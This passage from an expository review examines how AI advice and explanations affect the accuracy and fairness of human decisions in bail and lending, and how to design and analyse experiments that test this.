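Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several designs, including one that showed feature explanations and one that had people decide before seeing the advice. Online participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, report that every design with advice produced disparate interaction, in which advice sways people more for one racial group than for another, but that it was smallest when participants decided first. Deciding first also produced the most accurate estimates, so it did better than feature explanations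 on both measures.

Noti and Chen then asked whether people need to see the advice every time. They trained a second model to predict, from the case and a participant's first estimate, whether the advice would be closer to the truth than that estimate. In their experiment, 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 defendants. The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the squared error. The racial gap is how much more often participants rated Black defendants as high-risk than White defendants who had behaved the same way after release.

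| When participants saw the advice | Accuracy score | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 9.4 points |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 10.2 points |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 15.2 points |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 14.5 points |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 | 13.8 points |

Participants who decided first and then saw the advice were more accurate than those who never saw it, but they also treated the two groups less equally. The software's estimates had the widest gap between the groups, although only the participants had data on race. Deciding first may reduce the harm from biased advice, but it didn't prevent it here.

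Selective advice comes close to the kind of cue that officers need, because it appears only when their own estimate is probably worse than the advice. The second model was right about when to show the advice 74% of the time. When the advice differed from their own estimate, participants switched to exactly the advised estimate in 74% of cases under selective advice and 31% under constant advice. Participants were significantly more accurate with selective advice than with constant advice, and the small difference in the racial gap could easily be due to chance. With selective advice, they wrongly rated fewer of the harmless defendants as high-risk (23% against 38%), but they underestimated more of those who went on to break their release terms (51% against 42%).

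No design could achieve the result in the last row of the table, because it requires knowing the outcome beforehand. The result still shows that people had something to add, because their score was higher than the software's, which was about 0.80.

Asking people to decide first has two risks. It protects an officer's own judgement, including prejudices like those of the European hiring and banking professionals. It may also fail to make people think harder. Cau and Spano cite several studies warning that the gains can come from people agreeing more with the AI, including when it is wrong.

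### Missing facts, questions and written reasons

A note about information the model lacks might help officers use facts that only they have. Suppose Ana's record shows a year without work, and the officer has a letter showing that she was on parental leave. Like the training programme in Chan's experiment, the letter is a reason to distrust a refusal based on the gap, and a note that the model cannot distinguish leave from dismissal would make this clear. Since women take more parental leave, many of these corrections would also reduce the disparity.

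Schoeffer and colleagues recommend research on this kind of information but give no evidence that it makes decisions fairer. Officers may also need guidance to use it, as Chan's participants did. The effect on fairness depends on whose files contain the extra information. If officers ask only applicants they already like to explain a gap, that information could widen the disparity.

They also suggest an interface that answers questions. They cite a study of three areas of medicine in which doctors had to reconcile an AI's findings with their own knowledge, and another in which doctors could see how colleagues had responded to particular recommendations. Ana's officer might ask how often colleagues had approved nurses with large loans against the software's advice, and how many of those nurses had repaid. From the answer, the officer could estimate how often the software is wrong about people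 like her, which isn't possible from a feature attribution. But an officer has to think of the question first, and many of Chan's participants did not open even a ready-made explanation.

Language models can give reasons for their advice in full sentences without being asked. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measure how these written reasons affect different groups are hard to find. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) says that even basic comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions are scarce. The closest evidence is about biased advice in general. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures the leanings of language models on workplace questions, cites a study in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. People without the AI chose from each group at equal rates.

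A written rationale could reduce agreement with biased advice if it revealed the bias, but it could just as well make the bias seem justified. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, some participants who saw only a bar chart mistook a penalty against women's colleges for a judgement of the colleges' quality. A fluent paragraph about academic standards could make that mistake easier. The natural-language explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong, so there is little reason to assume that prose would alert people to wrong advice.

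### Correcting the model instead

A strong objection to this agenda is that if a lender can work out which refusals are probably wrong, it can change those recommendations itself rather than rely on officers to react to a cue. In the worked example, the officers missed 12 of the 30 wrong refusals even with good information.

Suppose Ana's lender finds that its deduction for women does not reflect any difference in repayment. It can set the weight to zero and refit the constant if necessary, or it can keep the model and lower the approval threshold for women. A deduction of 0.90 points lowers a 50% chance to 29%, so approving women from 29% and men from 50% would give the same decisions as removing the weight. Every woman would benefit, whichever officer handled her file.

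Noti and Chen's results partly support this objection. People with selective advice were only about as accurate as the software alone, scoring slightly worse on squared error and slightly better on unsquared error, but their decisions were significantly less unequal than the software's. The experiment did not include software with corrected thresholds, whose decisions might have been more accurate and more equal than the people's.

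Deck and colleagues describe methods that use LIME to find a model's reliance on protected features and then remove those features. Removing them can backfire when the model needs them to judge each group correctly. Hate speech, for example, uses different language for different targets, so a detector that cannot take the target into account may learn the patterns for the largest group and miss abuse of other groups.

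In several situations, a lender also can't correct the model, or can't do so fully:

- It rents the model from a supplier that won't change it.
- It has no record of applicants' gender, or doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, and so can't measure the bias.
- The law bars it from considering gender, which rules out a separate threshold for women, although it can still delete the gender weight.
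- The decisive fact, such as Ana's letter about parental leave, reaches the officer but not the model.

Even with a corrected model, a person with their own preferences makes the final decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that when software gave recruiters gender-balanced shortlists, gender bias decreased in some professions but persisted in others where recruiters had strong preferences.

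Correcting the model is therefore better than relying on overrides when the lender can measure a pattern and is allowed to change it. Designing for overrides is worthwhile when people have information that the model lacks. A cue calculated from the model's own data doesn't give them such information, so it is worth showing only if something prevents the lender from using it to improve the recommendation.

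### Equal acceptance, equal errors or fewer errors

Both remedies need a definite aim, and people don't agree on one by default. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for patients of two races. Participants considered equal accuracy fairest when they knew that separate models for each race performed equally well, or had no information about how those models performed. When one race's model performed better, they often preferred a combined system that kept the difference, but they were less tolerant of a difference that seemed to come from unbalanced data. Participants rated systems and didn't make decisions about people, but their ratings suggest that officers told only to "be fair" would pursue different aims depending on what else they had seen.

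The aims lead to different designs. The next table again uses the 200 applicants at Ana's lender, 100 women and 100 men. Half of each group would repay. The software refuses 60 women, 20 of them wrongly, and 40 men, 10 of them wrongly. The columns compare following every recommendation with three ways of overriding refusals. As in the worked example, the cue prompts officers to override 60% of wrong refusals and 15% of right ones.

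| | No overrides | 20 refused women approved at random | Cue on women's files | Cue on everyone's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 decisions | 60 | 66.7 | 54 | 52.5 |
| Would repay, turned down: women / men | 40% / 20% | 27% / 20% | 16% / 20% | 16% / 8% |
| Would default, approved: women / men | 20% / 40% | 47% / 40% | 32% / 40% | 32% / 49% |
| Parity ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

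A lender that wants equal acceptance rates would choose the random approvals, which achieve perfect parity but add errors. Its officers would need only a running count of approvals by group, and wouldn't have to know who will repay. Approving the 20 refused women with the best scores would usually produce fewer errors than choosing at random, but a computer can do that without an officer.

If the goal is equal error rates, the random approvals and the cue on women's files do about equally well. The random approvals leave both disparities at about seven points, while the cue leaves one at four points and the other at eight. To know when to stop overriding, the lender has to find out how many of the women and men it refuses would have repaid. Acceptance rates don't show this, so the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

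Putting the cue on everyone's files produces the fewest errors. But it also helps men and lowers the parity ratio to 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold, and it leaves a wider gap between women's and men's error rates than putting the cue only on women's files. A lender that wants fewer errors should accept these disparities and extend the cue to approvals, because the software wrongly approves 20 men and ten women whom no design in the table would catch. A lender that cares more about equality might prefer to show the cue only on women's files, but it would then give women a second look that it denies to men.

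## How to test whether an explanation makes decisions fairer

The cue in the lending example worked because officers overrode 60% of the wrong refusals and only 15% of the right ones, but those rates were assumptions. A lender has to run an experiment to learn how its own officers would react to a new screen. Suppose Ana's lender wants to know whether showing SHAP bars beside each recommendation leads its officers to treat women more fairly.

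### Which arms to compare

| Arm | What the lender learns from it |
|---|---|
| Officers without AI | How fair and accurate decisions would be if the lender dropped the software |
| AI without officers (needs no participants) | Whether the officers add anything |
| Advice without bars | The baseline for judging the bars |
| Advice with bars | What the bars change |

The effect of the bars is the difference between the arms with and without them. To decide whether to use the software at all, the lender also needs to compare both arms with officers working alone. Suppose the disparity in error rates between women and men is 15 points with plain advice, 10 with bars and 5 when officers work alone. Adding the bars reduces the disparity, but removing the AI would reduce it more.

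Studies often leave out one of the baselines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. But only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The occupation study by Schoeffer and colleagues had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether the advice itself made people treat women worse. The European experiment with hiring and banking professionals had no condition in which people received advice without explanations.

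Another arm could show bars that contain no real information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI about as much with such placebo explanations as with real ones. If officers respond to the placebo bars as they do to the real ones, the content of the real bars isn't causing the response.

Every arm that includes recommendations has to use the same ones. If the bars came with a newer model, the lender couldn't separate the effect of the display from that of the advice. The lender should also assign officers to arms at random. Each officer should stay in one arm, because someone who has seen bars for gender may go on suspecting the software after the bars disappear.

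It is harder to choose whether officers should record a decision before they see the advice. Without that first decision, agreement with the advice isn't evidence of reliance on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Recording the officers' own predictions also lets researchers calculate the best result anyone could achieve by combining those predictions with the advice, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends. But deciding first changes how people use advice, so the lender should require it only if officers will also work that way after the test. Otherwise, researchers can use the arm without AI to estimate the advice's average effect. If unaided officers approve 50% of the women in a set of files and officers with advice approve 42%, the advice lowered approvals by eight percentage points, but researchers can't tell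 which officers it swayed.

### Choosing the cases

Each file belongs to a woman or a man who would or would not repay, and the AI recommends approval or refusal. That makes eight types of case, and the experiment needs several of each. If it leaves out women the AI wrongly approves, for example, the lender won't learn whether the feature-importance bars make officers overlook such mistakes.

Drawing the files at random within each type is safer than choosing them by hand, because the researchers' idea of a good example may favour one result. The difficulty of the files also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) used the AI's predictions and human annotators' earlier answers to select ten cases for each of three combinations of human and AI performance.

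With equal numbers of each type, the AI is wrong half the time. This gives the lender enough wrong recommendations for a study, but it distorts the results for accuracy. For example, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. Their model was right about 98% of the cars in a test set, so they altered some of its input data to make it wrong about half the cars in the experiment.

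On average, the advice led participants to correct 0.60 wrong answers and abandon 1.00 right ones, a net loss of about 3.3 correct answers per 100 cars. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one for about 10% of its correct recommendations, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one for about 17% of its wrong recommendations. If they switched at the same rates with the model at its original accuracy, they would correct about 9.8 answers per 100 cars and abandon 0.3 right ones, a net gain of 9.5. The advice would start to help at an accuracy of about 62%.

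The lender can make the same adjustment by weighting each type of case by how common it is among real applications:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\,a_k$$

Here *a* is the share of correct decisions for one type of case and *w* is that type's share of real applications. The adjustment assumes that officers would behave the same way with a better AI, which is doubtful. People who keep noticing an AI's mistakes may stop taking its advice. A low error rate can also make the AI more accurate than the officers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. A follow-up at the real error rate would show whether the adjustment holds, but it would need many more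 files to include enough mistakes.

### Matched pairs and proxies

To measure whether officers treat women differently, the lender can make two copies of each file that differ only in gender. Any average difference in decisions between the copies is then due to gender. It is better to give the two copies to different officers, because an officer who sees both may notice what is being tested and treat them more equally than usual. The same problem may have affected bids in the rental experiment, where Wang and colleagues pointed out that the second host was of a different race.

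Matched copies hide bias that occurs through proxies. In the parole experiment, Daish and colleagues deliberately removed the links between proxies and protected attributes, even drawing new names and ages at random for the copied criminal histories. A lender, however, needs to know about those links.

Suppose the lender's model ignores gender and approves 30% of applicants from women's colleges and 60% of everyone else. If a fifth of the women applying went to such colleges, the model approves 54% of women and 60% of men. Changing only the gender on a file doesn't change the college or the recommendation, so an officer who followed every recommendation would show no gap in the matched pairs but a six-point gap among real applicants.

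Changing the college along with the gender doesn't fully solve this, because the two files would then differ in something that might be relevant to repayment. The lender needs matched pairs to measure how officers respond to gender itself, and files drawn from real applications, with the links between features intact, to measure the disparity women face in practice.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are how often officers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones, measured separately for women and men and for approvals and refusals. The lender can use these rates to calculate accuracy and both error-rate disparities. It should record each disparity as positive if it goes against women and negative if it goes against men, because unsigned gaps can shrink merely because people make more decisions, as the gaps in the parole experiment probably did.

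*Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, separates two things that can change when people override more. One is how well they tell good applicants from bad, written *d′*. The other is how much evidence they require before saying yes, written *c*. If officers approve a share *H* of those who would repay and a share *F* of those who would default, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

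where *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means a stricter standard. The 200 applicants at Ana's lender give these values:

| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Women, no overrides | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Women, after 20 overrides | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The overrides fit the pattern of an error shift, because they held women to the same standard as men without making anyone better at recognising who would repay.

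Accuracy alone can miss such changes, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, and the rest had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations said "yes" on weaker evidence than people without AI, while people who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without AI. The task had no demographic groups. In lending, the same kind of shift would change who gets a loan, and it could differ between women and men.

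### Why agreement, trust and perceived fairness are not enough

The rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of the quality of their decisions, as the example of Ben and Carla showed. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere between 33% and 100%, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

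Fairness ratings can't replace measurements of decisions either. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations lowered the gender model's fairness rating, yet participants accepted fewer women. The lender can still ask officers how fair they find the software, but only after their last decision, because the question could make them think about gender.

Researchers may also use such ratings to argue for *mediation*, meaning that the explanation changed an attitude and the attitude then changed the decisions. Random assignment supports only the claim that the explanation had an effect. As in the occupation study, the overrides may have come before the attitude, so the lender would have to change the attitude separately, for instance by letting a random half of each arm read a genuine audit of the model before they start. If the audit changed how fair officers thought the model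 was but not how often they overrode it, the explanation would be unlikely to affect decisions through perceived fairness. If both changed, the case for mediation would be stronger but still incomplete, since the audit's information about errors could also change overrides directly.

### What an accuracy study can say about fairness

The car-price experiment compared 102 people who saw SHAP explanations with 98 who didn't. It measured harmful switches, in which someone drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations directly reduce these switches by making the AI seem more transparent, but that this transparency also increases them by making people trust the AI's competence and hold it responsible for the result.

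The direct comparison between the two randomly assigned groups provides much weaker evidence than this account suggests. The published correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches is 0.105, which corresponds to about 0.29 more harmful switches per 12 cars. For helpful switches, the correlation is 0.039, or about 0.08 more per 12 cars. With 200 people, chance could easily produce either difference (*p* is roughly 0.14 for harmful switches and 0.58 for helpful ones).

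The rest of the account relies on questionnaires that participants filled in after the task. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The relationship turned negative only when the statistical model controlled for trust and responsibility, and trust and transparency were so closely correlated (0.77) that they are hard to separate. One responsibility question asked whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)". Someone who had adopted the AI's answer several times could truthfully agree, so the switching may have caused the rating.

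Cars don't belong to protected groups, so the experiment can't show whether explanations make decisions fairer. An average over all cases also doesn't show how errors are split between groups. Suppose the 0.29 extra harmful switches had occurred in a lending task with six wrong recommendations, three about women and three about men. If the switches were split evenly, the error rate on these cases would rise by about five percentage points for both groups and the disparity would stay the same. If they were all in cases about women, the disparity would change by almost ten points, as much as the gendered highlights changed the disparity in demotions in the occupation study.

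An explanation can make decisions fairer by exposing mistakes only if it helps people recognise wrong advice, and the experiment showed no sign that these SHAP displays did. Fairness could still have changed, because a shift in errors alone can change it.

### How many people and decisions

Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in an error-rate disparity from 19 to 10 points, roughly the fall in demotions in the occupation study. Say officers turn down 41% of the women who would repay and 22% of the men who would repay without bars, and 37% and 27% with them. Each officer judges *m* = 3 such women and three such men, along with other files that don't count towards this disparity.

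Decisions by the same person resemble each other, because some officers are stricter than others. Let the correlation between an officer's decisions about two people of the same gender be ρ = 0.1, and assume for now that decisions about women and men are uncorrelated. The variance of one officer's disparity is then

$$V = \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}\,\bigl[p_W(1-p_W) + p_M(1-p_M)\bigr]$$

where the two *p*'s are the error rates for women and men. This gives 0.165 without bars and 0.172 with them. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of officers in each arm must be

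$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.165+0.172)}{0.09^2} \approx 327$$

An experiment with 200 people per arm, as in the occupation study, would detect a fall of this size only about 59% of the time under these assumptions. More decisions per person help, but less so when the correlation is high:

| Women and men who would repay, per officer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 273 | 327 | 436 |
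| 6 of each | 137 | 205 | 341 |
| 12 of each | 69 | 143 | 293 |

The number of officers needed depends on the assumption that decisions about women and men are uncorrelated. If the AI tends to refuse women and approve men, an officer who generally follows it will turn down more women and fewer men, which makes the correlation negative. A correlation of −0.1 would raise the requirement from 327 to about 408 officers per arm. If instead some officers are strict with everyone, the correlation is positive and the lender needs fewer officers. A pilot study can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

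The analysis must also account for the correlation. With 12 people of each gender per officer and ρ = 0.1, a test that treats every decision as independent would produce a false positive about 18% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to calculate one disparity per officer and compare the averages. A mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and cases vary, can use the data more fully.

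Adding officers doesn't make up for having too few files. Both arms use the same files, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, but the bars may work better on some files than on others. Suppose their effect varies from file to file with a standard deviation of eight points. With files from three women and three men, this variation adds about 6.5 points of uncertainty to the change in disparity, however many officers take part. With 30 of each, it adds about two points. To cover more files, the lender can give officers different files from a large pool, as long as everyone judges the same number of each type.

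### Ratios and multiple tests

Averaging each person's parity ratio, as in the loan experiment, can make equal treatment look unequal. If officers have a 50% chance of approving each of five women and five men, the ratio of women's approvals to men's averages 1.19 once officers who approve no men are left out. Adding up all officers' approvals for each group before dividing largely removes the problem.

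Some measures of disparity exaggerate gaps when groups are small. Lum and colleagues show that recalculating these measures on many random resamples of the data, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, doesn't fix the problem, because resampling adds noise that inflates the measured gaps further.

Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the lender should name its main outcome before collecting data. If it treats both error-rate disparities as main outcomes and halves the significance level for each, it needs about 396 officers per arm instead of 327.

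Researchers should also decide in advance whose data to exclude, and the rule should not depend on the outcome they are measuring. In the rental experiment, Wang and colleagues excluded anyone who ever bid less than $20. If explanations had led some people to make very low bids, this rule would have removed part of the effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by basing exclusions on checks that participants complete before they see any advice.

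### From the experiment to the loan office

Most of these experiments recruit online workers, who may not behave like loan officers. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. The review also linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Both patterns come from comparing different experiments, which could differ in many other ways. Knowing more about the task doesn't necessarily prevent a shift in standards. Benk and Miller found that participants with more knowledge of the task were better at telling correct from incorrect but set the same standard of evidence as the rest. The lender should test its own officers if it can, or at least repeat the experiment with a smaller group of them.

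Incentives in the study should also resemble those people face at work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review, recommends matching them to the study's aim and to what motivates participants. In one arm of *When Thinking Pays Off*, participants earned a bonus only if they chose to solve a case independently and got it right, so they had a reason to ignore the AI regardless of what it displayed. Loan officers often have the opposite motive, because following the software is quicker and easier to defend. Paying for accuracy is reasonable if the lender also does, but it can reward discrimination when gender helps to predict the recorded outcome.

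Simulated advice lets researchers control every error. It is less suited to testing whether an explanation helps people find mistakes, because a real model's explanation may contain clues that an invented one lacks. Errors that researchers create by tampering with a model's inputs may also be easier or harder to spot than those the model makes on its own. Once researchers know how people respond to a controlled set of errors, the lender should repeat the experiment with the real model.

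A dozen decisions in one afternoon can't show what officers will do after a year. Even short experience can change how people decide. In Benk and Miller's experiment, two of the groups that saw recommendations lowered their standard of evidence between the first ten puzzles and the next ten. Officers might also start to ignore the bars as they get used to them. The lender could keep the arms running for several months and compare the first weeks with the last.

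The hardest problem is that the recorded outcomes may be biased. In parole research, "reoffended" usually means that the authorities recorded a new offence. Suppose half of Black prisoners and half of White prisoners reoffend, but the records capture 80% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the White ones. A judge who predicted every case correctly would appear to have wrongly denied parole to 17% of the Black prisoners without a recorded offence and 29% of the White ones. This disparity of 12 percentage points would come entirely from the records.

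Lenders face a similar problem if they give men more time to catch up on late payments before recording a default. A larger sample would not correct this. The lender can check whether its conclusions hold under different definitions of repayment, or add a task where it can observe everyone's result directly, as the European experiment did with its arithmetic test.

### Checklist for reading a published claim

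- Did the researchers measure final decisions, or only trust, perceived fairness or agreement with the AI?
- Did people with and without the explanation receive the same recommendations and make the same number of decisions?
- How fair and accurate were people without AI, and the AI without people?
- How often was the AI wrong in the experiment, and how often is it wrong in use?
- Did the disparity fall because people overrode more wrong recommendations, or because they overrode more of everything?
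- Could the cases reveal bias that runs through proxies?
- Did the analysis account for repeated decisions by the same person, small numbers of cases and the number of tests?
- If the paper explains why the effect occurred, did the researchers vary that cause or only measure it?
- Who decided, what did they stand to gain, and could the recorded outcomes be biased?
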